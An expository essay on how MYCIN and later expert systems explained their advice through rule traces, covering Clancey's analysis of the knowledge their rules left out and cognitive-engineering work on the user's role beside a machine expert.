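# Why rule-trace explanations in expert systems failed users, and what that teaches about language-model reasoning

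## Expert systems and how MYCIN explained itself

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying encoded knowledge of a narrow field. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, is one of the earliest and best known. It used a physician's typed answers to work out which bacteria were probably causing a serious infection, and then recommended antibiotics. It never went into routine clinical use, but its design influenced a generation of later programs.

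Part of that influence came from the way MYCIN explained its advice. A physician who doubted a question or a conclusion could type a short command, and the program would display, in English, the rules it had applied or was trying to apply. This display is called a rule trace. Researchers later found that rule traces served programmers better than the physicians, students and technicians they were meant to help, and proposed several remedies. A similar question now arises about language models, many of which write intermediate text before an answer and show some of it to the user.

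### Rules, certainty factors and backward chaining

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as production rules, which are if-then statements that link conditions to a conclusion or an action. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints one of them, Rule 009, in both English and the programming language LISP. The rule applies if an organism is gram-negative, as shown by a standard laboratory stain, and is a coccus, meaning that it is round. The rule's conclusion is that the organism is Neisseria, with a certainty factor of 0.8.

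A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how strongly one should believe a rule's conclusion if its conditions definitely held. The English version of a rule renders 0.8 as "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.2 as "weakly suggestive evidence" and 1.0 as "definite". The factors are not probabilities, and MYCIN combined them as evidence came in. In one consultation, three rules in turn raised the cumulative factor for E. coli to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. When one rule supported a property of an organism at 0.8 and another counted against it at 0.2, MYCIN combined them into a factor of 0.6.

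The program chose which rules to try by backward chaining, working from a goal back to the facts that would settle it. To identify an organism, for example, MYCIN collects and tries the rules that draw conclusions about identity. Rule 003 requires the organism's category, so finding the category becomes a subgoal. Rule 037 can supply a category, but one of its conditions concerns whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule draws a conclusion about that, so the program prompts the physician for the answer. With few exceptions, then, MYCIN displayed a question because a particular rule required the answer, and its explanations made use of this link.

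### Who wanted explanations

The people who build an expert system want explanations that help them find its mistakes. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group's own history of the work, says that physicians, the professionals who take the system's advice, are morally and legally responsible for acting on a recommendation, so they have to understand it and sometimes need persuading. Students want to learn the subject. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, divide the audience similarly into knowledge engineers (the programmers who turn an expert's knowledge into rules), sophisticated users who want assurance, and naive users or students who want instruction.

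These people may want different things from an explanation. A trace lists the rules the program used and the facts that satisfied them. A justification gives grounds for thinking that a rule or step is reasonable. In an example from Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), one of MYCIN's rules guides the choice of carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic. A trace can show this rule but not the reason for it, because the rule doesn't include the reason. The two drugs reinforce each other against serious infections with the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa, which a specialist already knows but a novice does not.

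Whether an explanation helps its reader is a question for cognitive engineering as well as computer science. Cognitive engineering studies how people perceive, decide and solve problems when working with complex machines, in places such as cockpits, control rooms and repair shops. Its researchers judge a machine by what the person and machine accomplish together.

The MYCIN group believed from early on that physicians would want explanations. A 1973 essay by Gorry, a researcher at M.I.T., strengthened this belief. His group had built a program that made good decisions about acute kidney failure, and he argued that experts could use and improve such a program directly only if it gave its reasons in terms a physician could understand. The belief rested on intuition for several years, until Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed physicians about it in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*.

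Their sample had two parts. Eighty-five physicians had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980 and filled in the questionnaire beforehand. The other 61 came from a random mailing to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians, of whom 41% replied. (The group's history gives the total as 200, but the survey itself reports 146.) Among other things, the physicians rated fifteen statements about what a computer consultation system should be able to do, on a five-point scale that ran from −2 to +2. A positive score meant that they thought the capability important. Some of the mean ratings were these:

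| A consultation system should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and flexible enough to use at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
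| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

The physicians rated explanation highest of the fifteen demands, and they did not require a system to be free of error before accepting it. They also agreed more closely about explaining decisions (standard deviation 0.80) than about errors in diagnosis (1.31). Their expectations of how computers would affect medicine varied with their backgrounds, but their demands did not. Half of the tutorial's participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, and their demands had risen overall but ranked in the same order.

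Teach and Shortliffe are inconsistent about how far their survey result generalises. They warn that nearly all their respondents had academic ties and that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, yet in their recommendations they see no reason why a national survey should come out very differently. The warning is the safer position. The statement that the physicians endorsed was also about the ability to explain decisions in general, and did not specify a rule trace, which is what MYCIN provided. The recommendations that follow from the survey ask for much more than a replay of rules. They call for advice with a justification that physicians find understandable and persuasive, preferably fitted to what the particular user already knows.

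### WHY, HOW and the record of a consultation

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, the program's original developer, added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in LISP. At their weekly meetings, the research group agreed that showing the same rule in English would give a physician at least a partial reason for the question on the screen, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added another command, HOW. His work became part of TEIRESIAS, a program that let medical experts inspect and extend MYCIN's knowledge.

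The translator was fairly simple because every rule was built from the same library of 60 basic functions. Each function had an English template with blanks for the details, so a new rule that used these functions needed no new explanatory text.

The commands also needed a record of the consultation. As MYCIN ran, it built what the group called a history tree, in which each node represented a goal. The node recorded the question MYCIN had asked about that goal, or the rules it had tried. For each rule, the node showed whether it had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. When a rule created a subgoal, MYCIN placed the subgoal's node under the node for the goal that the rule was meant to settle.

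When a user typed WHY in reply to a question, MYCIN first restated the command as a full question, asking why it was important to determine this piece of information. It then found the rule that needed the information and printed the rule's number, the goal it served, the conditions already established, the conditions still open, and the conclusion that would follow, with its certainty factor. A second WHY applied to the goal just printed, so repeating the command took the user up the chain of goals towards the purpose of the whole consultation. HOW, followed by the number of an item on the screen, took the user down the chain. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the user asked how MYCIN had established that an organism could grow with or without oxygen, and the reply named Rule 027. When the user asked the same about the organism's gram stain, the program replied that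 the user had supplied it in answer to question 11. HOW could also list rules that the program had yet to try.

Hasling and colleagues print a consultation about a patient called Mary that shows how MYCIN moved from a question up to the goal behind it. Question 42 was whether Mary lived in a crowded environment, and the user typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine which organisms, other than those visible in cultures or smears, might be causing the infection. It had already established that the infection was meningitis, that a stain of the pending spinal fluid culture had shown no organisms, and that the infection was bacterial. Under Rule 533, if Mary did live in a crowded environment, there would be weakly suggestive evidence (0.2) that Neisseria meningitidis was one of the organisms responsible.

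The user typed WHY again, this time to ask why those organisms mattered. The program answered with Rule 092, which was for deciding Mary's treatment. Its conditions are stages of a consultation, unlike those of Rule 533, which are medical findings. The program must have gathered information about cultures, smears, suspected infections and drugs; it must have tried to deduce which organisms required treatment; and the consultation must have covered organisms that the laboratory had not seen. It could then choose the best therapy from the drugs likely to work, or report that Mary needed none. If the user had typed HOW with the number of the condition about meningitis, the program would have gone down the tree to the rules or typed answers that supported it.

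A physician could learn from these two replies that the answer about crowding was weak evidence about a single organism, and that the line of reasoning ended in the choice of a drug. The replies did not explain why crowding favours that organism, or why the program had settled on meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, because the rules did not record those reasons.

After the consultation, the user could type questions in ordinary English, and a separate question-answering program searched the history tree and the rules for the reply. The program processed English crudely, as its developers admitted. It reduced each question to root words using a dictionary of about 1,400 terms, matched the result against some 50 patterns to classify the question, and passed it to a routine written for that type. This was workable because the vocabulary of infectious disease was narrow. When asked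 why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program replied that only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that one of the rule's conditions, a round organism, was already false. When asked why it had not used Rule 112, it replied that the rule would have caused circular reasoning, and offered to list the steps. It had needed a matching earlier organism to find the current organism's identity, the organism's use of oxygen to find that match, and the organism's category to determine its use of oxygen. Rule 112 would have inferred the category from the identity.

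### Why the traces were accurate

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the answer. MYCIN's traces had high fidelity because the translator turned into English the same code that the program ran when it applied a rule. The program also wrote the history tree as it worked, so there was no separate account of the reasoning that could differ from the original.

In the chapter *Explanation* (1980), Davis puts accuracy above every other design goal for MYCIN's explanations, including comprehensibility. He describes a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where the program's behaviour was unimpressive or hard to follow, which he resisted because a debugging tool had to show what the program was really doing. He openly assumes that a recap of a program's actions can be an effective explanation if it has the right level of detail. A chess program that explains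 a move by reporting that it "picked the best choice" gives too little detail, while one that lists the operations of the machine's registers gives far too much. For MYCIN, Davis chose the application of one rule as the basic unit of explanation.

Even at that level a long chain could be tedious, so Davis gave users a way to shorten it. He used −log(CF), where CF is a rule's certainty factor, as a rough measure of how much information the rule carried. A rule that merely states a definition has a factor of 1.0 and measures zero, while a rule with a factor of 0.9 measures about 0.105 in natural logarithms. The program scaled the total distance from the current question to the top goal to 10, so typing WHY 4 produced one answer that covered about four-tenths of it. In Davis's example, this merged three rules, with factors of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, into a single sentence. He conceded that the measure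 had no formal basis and ignored what the user already knew, but he valued it as a way to adjust the level of detail. The shortened explanations omitted steps without substituting different ones.

MYCIN could not explain all of its behavior faithfully. It chose among drugs partly with complex LISP code outside the rules, which neither WHY nor HOW could explain. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from a start-up routine with its own mechanisms, and users who asked about them could find some perplexing operations. Explanations of what the program would do next had a weaker basis than explanations of what it had done, which could draw on a record. *Conclusions* (1980), the closing chapter of the same work, explains that the explanation program handled future actions with code that simulated MYCIN's control structure. When programmers changed the real control structure,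 they often had to make significant changes to the explanation program too.

### Debugging, and the spread to commercial shells

Traces were best suited to debugging. If MYCIN identified the wrong organism, a medical expert could ask how it had reached that conclusion, read the rules that contributed, and trace a doubtful condition back through the rules behind it until a bad rule turned up. The expert could also ask why the program had rejected the right organism and find out which condition of which rule had failed. Either search led to the numbered rule that needed repair. *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980) starts from a case in which an expert noticed that MYCIN had deduced the wrong identities and used the explanation commands to find the fault himself. A rule number was much less useful to a physician in the middle of a consultation, who mainly answered the program's questions.

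The evidence that traces helped with debugging comes from the people who built them. The group's history reports that both medical experts and knowledge engineers found explanations valuable for debugging, and there is no reason to doubt it. But Davis acknowledged in *Conclusions* that TEIRESIAS was still rough and that no users had yet tested it rigorously.

MYCIN's explanation mechanism was easy to reuse because very little of it was medical. WHY and HOW needed goals, rules and a record of which rule had served which goal, and any program that chained backwards through rules could provide these. The Stanford group kept the explanation features almost unchanged in EMYCIN, a shell, which is an expert system without its subject knowledge, so that a developer can add rules for a new field. Commercial shells followed. Tong, in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, reports that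 almost all of them had adopted MYCIN's type of explanation and could tell users why the program was asking a question, how it had reached a conclusion, and what the current rule or variable was. Most shells could explain the rules themselves only by displaying text that a developer had written in advance. Tong makes these remarks in passing, in a paper on machine translation, and gives no count of products, so they are better evidence that the approach was common than of exactly how common it was.

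### The one reading of "why"

Davis had seen a basic limit of the method before most of this copying took place. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) traces the admission to Davis's 1976 work. In MYCIN, the command WHY always meant "Which rule needs this information, and which goal does that rule serve?" But a user might want to know something else. *Explanation* lists some of the possibilities, such as why the program asked about this instead of something else, or why it asked now. Davis called these valid questions about the system and wrote that his framework had no way to answer them.

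Davis gave a further example from Rule 050. When the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen, the rule treats an infection caught in hospital as weak evidence (0.2) for Pseudomonas. A newcomer might ask why such an organism in a hospital is likely to be Pseudomonas. The answer is that certain bacteria are very common in hospitals. Davis acknowledged that such questions can go on indefinitely (why are they more common there?) and that a program may reasonably stop at some point. But MYCIN could not give even the first answer, because nothing in the system represented that fact about hospital bacteria.

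## GUIDON and what MYCIN's rules left out

The limits Davis had noticed became a practical problem when the Stanford group tried to teach medicine with MYCIN. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, a chapter of the group's book on the project, reprints Shortliffe's 1974 prediction that medical students would probably make up a large share of MYCIN's regular users, because they could learn so much by asking for advice and then for explanations.

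William Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and took teaching as his thesis topic. He wrote in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* that MYCIN on its own was a passive teacher. Students had to ask an exhaustive series of questions to uncover all its lines of reasoning, and the replies took no account of what they already knew. He therefore built GUIDON, a tutoring program that taught MYCIN's rules and was running by early 1979. The group assumed that the rules already contained the medical knowledge and that GUIDON only had to add teaching methods.

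### A case with GUIDON

Before each session, MYCIN solved a case from a library of more than 100 physician-approved cases, and GUIDON kept the resulting tree of goals and rules. The student then played the consultant. GUIDON gave the patient's age, sex, race and laboratory reports, and the student asked for further facts and proposed diagnoses. GUIDON compared the student's questions and diagnoses with MYCIN's. Only about a fifth of MYCIN's roughly 450 rules contributed to a typical case, but these were still too many to discuss, so about 200 tutoring rules determined what GUIDON raised and when it gave hints or quizzes.

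GUIDON also estimated which rules the student knew. Suppose a burned patient had caught meningitis in hospital and had a low white blood count. MYCIN's rules for hospital infections and for low white blood counts both point to E. coli, Klebsiella and Pseudomonas, while its rule for burns points to Pseudomonas alone. If the student named only Pseudomonas, GUIDON inferred that the student had considered the burns but missed the other two clues.

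The method failed in a dialogue that Clancey (1986) described as pivotal in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*. A student suggested that Neisseria meningitidis might be causing the infection and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that an age of 34 was not evidence for that organism. But one of MYCIN's rules treats an age between 15 and 55 as evidence for it. The rule could not apply because MYCIN had not yet settled its other conditions, and GUIDON had no information showing that age was the condition medically connected to Neisseria. The student had probably thought of meningitis from a few early signs and then of a likely organism, while MYCIN would not consider the organism until it had evaluated the evidence for meningitis and for a bacterial cause.

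GUIDON was no better at advising students what to do next. In August 1978 John Brown, who had built earlier tutoring programs, pressed the group to say what expertise GUIDON was meant to teach. He said there had to be some "glue" holding the inferences together, and asked, "What makes a rule click?" The question had not come up during the years spent building MYCIN, which could solve cases without an answer to it.

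MYCIN's explanation commands could not show students the knowledge that connects the rules, because they could display only rules and goals. The evidence is a few sample dialogues and a close study of the rules. Clancey did not measure what students learned from GUIDON, so his work is stronger evidence of what the explanations lacked than of how much this harmed learning.

### Strategy, structure and support

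In his 1983 paper, Clancey divided the knowledge missing from MYCIN's rules into three kinds. Strategic knowledge covers which goals, hypotheses and questions to pursue, and in what order. Structural knowledge consists of the classifications, such as kinds of disease, that connect a strategy to the relevant rules. Support knowledge is the causal or factual basis that justifies a rule.

His main example is Rule 543, the steroids rule. It applies when the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is taking corticosteroids. It then gives evidence for E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2) and Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1).

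In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether a patient was a compromised host (someone with weakened defences against infection). The user typed WHY three times. MYCIN first replied that a patient who was not a compromised host was definitely not immunosuppressed, then that a patient who was not immunosuppressed had definitely not received corticosteroids, and finally displayed the steroids rule. All three replies were accurate, but a student could read them without learning what steroids have to do with E. coli.

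The support knowledge for this rule is that steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. The structural knowledge places both halves of the rule in wider classes. Steroids are among the current medications that can compromise a host, and the three organisms are gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. The general pattern linking these classes is that, in bacterial meningitis, a compromised host suggests unusual organisms. The strategic knowledge is that a physician listing possible causes should look for factors that broaden the list. A teacher with all three kinds of knowledge could explain why the question about J. Smith's defences was worth asking at that stage and why the answer mattered.

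### The tetracycline rule

Clancey first ran into the problem of support knowledge in a much shorter rule, which prevents MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight years old (seven in his later accounts). In April 1975 he wrote an essay asking why this rule was so difficult to understand. He recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

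The 1983 paper fills in the steps between the child's age and the advice:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug settles in the growing bones through a chemical process, chelation.
3. The child's teeth become permanently discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

The second and third steps are biology, and the fourth is a social judgement about how people want to look. MYCIN's rule leaves out both the biology and the judgement. The list is also incomplete, because someone could still ask how chelation works and which molecules it involves, and the answers would soon lead into the theory of chemical bonds.

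Davis had noticed the same difficulty, and Clancey proposed where an explanation should stop. He argued that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches a pattern they already accept. Most of MYCIN's rules against giving a drug rest on some undesirable change to the body, such as nausea or diarrhoea. Once readers learn that tetracycline discolours teeth, they can see that it fits this pattern, and few will ask why black teeth are undesirable. The right stopping point therefore depends on the reader's purpose and prior knowledge, and MYCIN had no record of either.

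A physician who knows the reason for the rule can also tell when to break it. If tetracycline is the only drug available and the infection could kill the child, discoloured teeth are the lesser harm. Nothing in the rule itself indicates this exception.

### Four kinds of justification

Causal rules like this one need the longest explanations. Clancey found four kinds of justification among MYCIN's rules:

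| Kind | What the rule rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | the properties of a class | a gram-negative rod that cannot grow in oxygen may be Bacteroides (0.6) |
| Cause | a link between a disease and its causes or effects | a child under eight should not receive tetracycline |
| World fact | common knowledge about people and the world | a male patient is not pregnant |
| Domain fact | a definition within medicine | if the gut absorbs an oral drug poorly, the patient has not received it adequately |

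Clancey thought that naming the property, fact or definition was enough to explain identification rules, world facts and domain facts. Causal rules are harder to explain, partly because physicians understand some causes much better than others. Most of MYCIN's causal rules describe medical complications, where physicians know which condition leads to which but not the details of how.

The rules' certainty factors are also hard to interpret, because a factor in a causal rule usually combines how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. The English wording of a trace conveys only the likelihood.

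Explaining a causal rule can involve more general ideas, as Clancey's leukopenia rule shows. If a complete blood count is available and the white blood count is below 2.5 units, the rule suggests E. coli (0.75), Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.5) and Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.5). Clancey explained that a count this low indicates leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells. Leukopenia is a form of immunosuppression, which makes the patient a compromised host. Compromised hosts are prone to infection by organisms that normally live in the body, including gram-negative rods such as the three in the rule. MYCIN could not have given this explanation because it had no entry for leukopenia and its rules did not include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium.

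Clancey also wrote a small program to show that a computer could generate explanations of this type. It restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a typical infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to the bacterium Diplococcus pneumoniae, its explanation was that alcoholics can breathe in secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat, and that they are compromised hosts. The reader still had to know that Diplococcus normally lives in the mouth and throat and travels through the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining.

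### What the order of clauses and rules concealed

MYCIN tested the conditions of a rule, which the group called clauses, from first to last, so their order determined the order in which it pursued its subgoals. This is easy to miss because the conditions look like an unordered list, since all of them must hold.

Rule 535, the alcoholic rule, applies when the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. It provides weak evidence for Diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3) and E. coli (0.2). Clancey and Letsinger analyzed a version of this rule in *NEOMYCIN* and found several kinds of knowledge implicit in it.

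The rule's author put the clause about meningitis before the one about bacterial meningitis so that the program would move from the general to the specific: whether there is an infection, whether it is meningitis, whether it is bacterial, and which organism is responsible. MYCIN could not give this reason in Mary's consultation because the strategy was recorded only in the order of the clauses.

The age clause, by contrast, stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Clancey called this a screening clause. It leaves unstated the social fact that children are not usually alcoholics. Age has no causal connection with Diplococcus in this rule, whereas in the rule that led to GUIDON's mistake, age was itself the evidence for Neisseria. MYCIN's notation represented the two clauses in the same way, which is why GUIDON rejected a sensible answer.

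The clause about circumstantial evidence rests on the principle that such evidence counts for less when the laboratory can see organisms in a culture. In that case, a companion rule still counts alcoholism but gives it less weight. Forty pairs of MYCIN's rules follow the same principle, but it isn't written in any of them.

The order of the rules themselves had no medical basis. In one consultation MYCIN asked in turn about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, epiglottitis, ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. Alcoholism and removal of the spleen both bear on Diplococcus pneumoniae, but three unrelated questions came between them. MYCIN gathered all the rules that could identify an organism and tried them in numerical order, the order in which the developers had entered them. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert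 System*, called this order fixed but "completely arbitrary".

These two problems need different remedies. The people who wrote the rules had reasons for the order of the clauses, and Clancey could recover those reasons by consulting them for many hours. The order of the rules themselves had no medical reason behind it, so if a student had asked why MYCIN left burns until last, the only truthful answer would have been a rule number. A better explanation program could not have given a better answer until MYCIN itself selected its questions on medical grounds, which was one aim of the redesigned system, NEOMYCIN.

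Davis had already added metarules to MYCIN, which are rules about which other rules to try first. For a pelvic abscess, one metarule gives moderate support (0.4) to trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, before rules that mention gram-positive rods. This order is more sensible, but Clancey pointed out that the metarule, like the ordinary rules, leaves out the reasons behind it. It does not record that Enterobacteriaceae are the more likely cause of pelvic infections, or that physicians should consider common causes first.

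### Why not write deeper rules?

Clancey considered whether MYCIN's developers could have written the skipped causal steps as rules too, so that the program would reason through them and an ordinary trace would display them. He argued that this would often fail.

One difficulty is that physicians cannot observe many of the steps in the causal model. They often use the diagnosis to infer how an organism entered the body, so the route of entry is little help in reaching the diagnosis. A program that reasoned backwards through the model would have to establish facts that physicians can only assume.

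He also argued that experts do not usually reason this way. When he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often could not, or they answered slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps stay much the same from one patient to the next, so physicians don't need to go through them each time. They think about causes when a finding is strange. If Streptococcus viridans, which normally lives in the mouth, turns up in the heart, they ask about recent dental work. They also use causes to check that a finished diagnosis makes sense. But the main difficulty in diagnosing meningitis is keeping track of many possible causes at once, and students who derived every step from a model of the disease would be inefficient at it.

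This argument rests partly on Clancey's own interviews. Clancey and Letsinger also cite half a decade of psychological research on medical problem-solving, and records of experts working on cases that MYCIN had also solved. The claim that the rules left out what their authors knew accurately describes the strategies and classifications that Clancey recovered from those authors. It is less true of causes, because he allowed that an expert's causal model might be incomplete, or that the expert might never have learned one.

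He concluded that a program should represent strategy and structure separately from its rules, and should keep support knowledge alongside the rules even where the two overlap. If MYCIN had displayed support knowledge, such as the chain from tetracycline to discoloured teeth, it would have given a good reason for its advice but not a faithful report of its reasoning, because the program had only checked the patient's age.

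A justification can even be useful without being true. Medical students were long taught to think of bacteria as "eating glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey noted that biological research had discredited this explanation, but that it remained a good memory aid.

The shallow rules could also fail in unusual cases. Meningitis caused by the fungus Coccidioides once broke out in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where patients normally caught it. Freak winds had carried the fungus to them. A physician who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed them.

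### Justifications as design rationales

In 1993, ten years after the paper appeared, Clancey still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was sound. But he had changed his mind about justifications, which he had originally treated as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now preferred to call a justification a design rationale, an account of why the builders changed their model, including where the previous version had fallen short in use. He wrote that people can offer any number of rationalisations for or against a rule, and that circumstances change.

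The tetracycline rule shows why this correction is reasonable. Chelation explains how the drug discolours teeth, which supports the rule but does not prove it correct. It does not settle the exact age limit, or how much healthy teeth should count against a dangerous infection. Somebody made those choices and might later revise them.

Clancey also questioned whether making knowledge explicit had achieved as much as he once thought. The builders could replace a screening clause with a separate rule stating that a patient under 13 is probably not an alcoholic. But MYCIN would understand alcoholism no better, so he doubted that the change made the rule's meaning more explicit.

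His broadest criticism was of how the project pictured teaching. The group had imagined knowledge passing from experts to the program and then to users, who supposedly had little to contribute. He wrote that if he were starting again, he would take the original MYCIN to the medical school before building GUIDON, show students what it could do, and then challenge them to defeat it by finding new cases in the clinic and explaining why it failed.

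## Technicians working with a machine expert

Clancey traced the faults of MYCIN's explanations to knowledge missing from its rules. Researchers in cognitive engineering instead criticized the role such programs left for the user. A person who only types in facts and then accepts or rejects an answer has little part in solving the problem, and even a well-written explanation comes too late to change that.

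David Woods made this criticism in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), while working at the research centre of the engineering company Westinghouse. He asked designers to treat the person and the machine as a single problem-solving unit, a joint cognitive system, which he and Erik Hollnagel had described two years earlier. He wanted designers to judge the unit by what the two achieve together, which should be better than what either could do alone.

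### The user as data gatherer and filter

Woods examined a hypothetical computer consultant. He left readers to decide how closely it resembled existing expert systems, but he reported that developers had built some on this plan and that commercial pressure favoured it. A session has five steps:

1. The user starts the program.
2. The program asks for the data it needs.
3. The program offers a solution.
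4. The user may ask for an explanation, if the program can give one.
5. The user acts on the solution or overrides it.

MYCIN's consultations had much the same form.

Designers of expert systems concentrate on making the machine's solutions usually correct. But the program cannot examine a patient or open a piece of equipment, so designers typically leave the user to collect the data and carry out the decision. Woods observed that designers were using the human as an interface between the machine and its environment. The user also has to catch the machine's bad solutions, a job Woods called filtering.

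The program also controls the interaction, because it chooses the questions and their order. A command like WHY shows users the reason for a question but does not let them pursue a better question. Woods cited research showing that machine control can seriously harm the performance of both the user and the whole system. That research included studies of office work at video displays and of a steel mill, so it applies to expert systems only by analogy.

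A later experiment, reported in *Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance*, compared several ways for an expert system to present advice to operators as events unfolded. The results supported the principle that an interface should direct operators' attention to where it is most needed. But on less critical cases that were still important, operators did better when they chose for themselves where to look. Machine control of attention therefore had both a benefit and a cost, which Woods's analysis doesn't bring out.

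The user's final decision is also harder than "accept or override" suggests. Programs of this kind often list possible diagnoses with a number beside each. The user must decide whether to act on the one with the highest number or on a less likely one that would be more dangerous to miss, and what to do when several numbers are high or none are. Woods added that the numbers are usually valid only as a ranking, but the display makes it easy for users to read meaning into the differences between them. A diagnosis that scores 0.8 has better support than one that scores 0.4, but not necessarily twice as much.

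He took an example from Finegold (1984), who described engineers using a program to lay out integrated circuits. The program takes over the whole job but leaves five wires unconnected for the engineer to fix. The engineer does not know why the program put the parts where it did, or why it could not place the last wires, and so has to rethink the layout from the beginning.

### Responsibility without authority

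The person using a machine expert remains responsible for the outcome. Woods asked whether users also had the authority to depart from the machine's advice. They do in principle, but he expected many to settle into a habit if, in practice, they could only accept or reject the advice. Some would always reject it, perhaps by finding grounds to call the machine unreliable. Others would never override it, because the penalty for a mistaken override was too high.

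Woods called this conflict a responsibility/authority double bind. Researchers had already observed it with simpler decision aids and in automated control. It arises less often between people, because someone who refers a problem to a human specialist generally hands over both the responsibility and the authority.

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) explains that after a bad outcome, other people can blame even a careful user for rejecting advice that was right or following advice that was wrong. They can also blame a user who correctly rejected wrong advice but then failed to solve the problem unaided. These critics judge the user's decision knowing how the case ended, which the user could not know at the time.

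The same bind can occur without a computer. Woods and colleagues summarise research by Hirschhorn (1993) at a nuclear power plant. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's managers required staff to follow written procedures word for word, but the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another. Staff were at fault if they broke a procedure or if they followed one that turned out to be inadequate. They could request changes, but the process was slow. They coped by working partly in secret, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

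This comparison suggests that the difficulty lies in how an organisation divides control and blame, and that better explanations can solve only part of it. An explanation may help a technician decide whether the machine is wrong, but the organisation can still punish the technician for acting on that judgement.

### Troubleshooting by question and answer

Roth, Bennett and Woods studied these problems directly in 1987, with technicians who used an expert system to troubleshoot equipment. Woods and colleagues later described a form of cooperation in which the program asks questions and the user answers them, on the assumption that the program can solve the problem by itself if it receives the correct data. Users who want to reason about the fault have to do so in parallel with the program.

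They report that this arrangement proved "very brittle in the face of complicating factors". A brittle system works when events follow its design but has few ways to recover when they don't. The complications they list are new situations, special local conditions, mistakes in following the instructions, and bugs in the expert system itself. They don't give the number of technicians, sessions or failures in their summary. Woods was also an author of both works. The summary is good evidence of the kinds of trouble that arose, but not of how common they were.

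An ordinary slip can cause such a breakdown. Suppose the program asks for the voltage at one terminal and the technician measures it at the neighbouring one. The program then rules out the power supply, which is the real fault, and asks about other parts. Every later question follows correctly from the rules and the false reading. A technician who knew how the equipment worked might notice that the diagnosis no longer fitted its behaviour, but one who was only answering questions would probably continue.

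A rule trace could help somewhat here, because a command like MYCIN's HOW would show that the program had taken the voltage from the technician's own answer. But the technician would first need to suspect that answer, and nothing in the trace would distinguish it from the correct ones.

Research on nuclear plant operators, which Woods and colleagues also summarise, suggests that there are risks too when technicians take a more active part and follow the program less closely. Operators using paper instructions during simulated and real accidents failed in two ways. Some kept following the instructions by rote when changing circumstances called for something else. Others correctly saw that the standard response was inadequate but adapted it badly, for example by missing a side effect. Passive users are more prone to the first kind of failure and active users to the second, so active users need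 information that helps them adapt well.

An experiment by Smith and Goodman (1984), described in the same summary, indicates what that information might be. People assembling an electrical circuit made fewer errors when their instructions explained how the steps related to the device's structure and function than when the instructions only listed the steps. This result fits Clancey's argument about the knowledge missing from rule traces, although the experiment did not involve an expert system.

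Longer, more precise instructions would not remove the need for this knowledge. Woods and colleagues argue that designers rarely have the resources to prepare for every exception. If they tried, the extra wording would probably make the instructions harder to follow in ordinary cases.

### Diagnosing document machines by telephone

The user's role is more complicated when they cannot see the equipment. Whalen and Vinkhuyzen (2000), in *Expert systems in (inter)action*, studied call-takers who used an expert system to diagnose faults in document machines over the telephone. Only the customer could see the machine, and the program could use only what the call-taker entered after talking to the customer.

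Whalen and Vinkhuyzen criticise how most developers divide work between machines and people. These developers assume that machines can, at least in principle, do whatever people do, and then ask which tasks to give to each. This encourages them to build systems that contain most or all of the knowledge needed for a job, and to limit the user's knowledge largely to entering data and retrieving information.

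This is close to Woods's complaint about the data gatherer, but the two accounts propose different remedies. Woods described people and computers as cognitive systems and saw how to divide decision tasks between them as one of the main design problems. Whalen and Vinkhuyzen grant that this question has some use, but they think it matters more to build tools that account for the fundamental differences between how people act and how machines operate.

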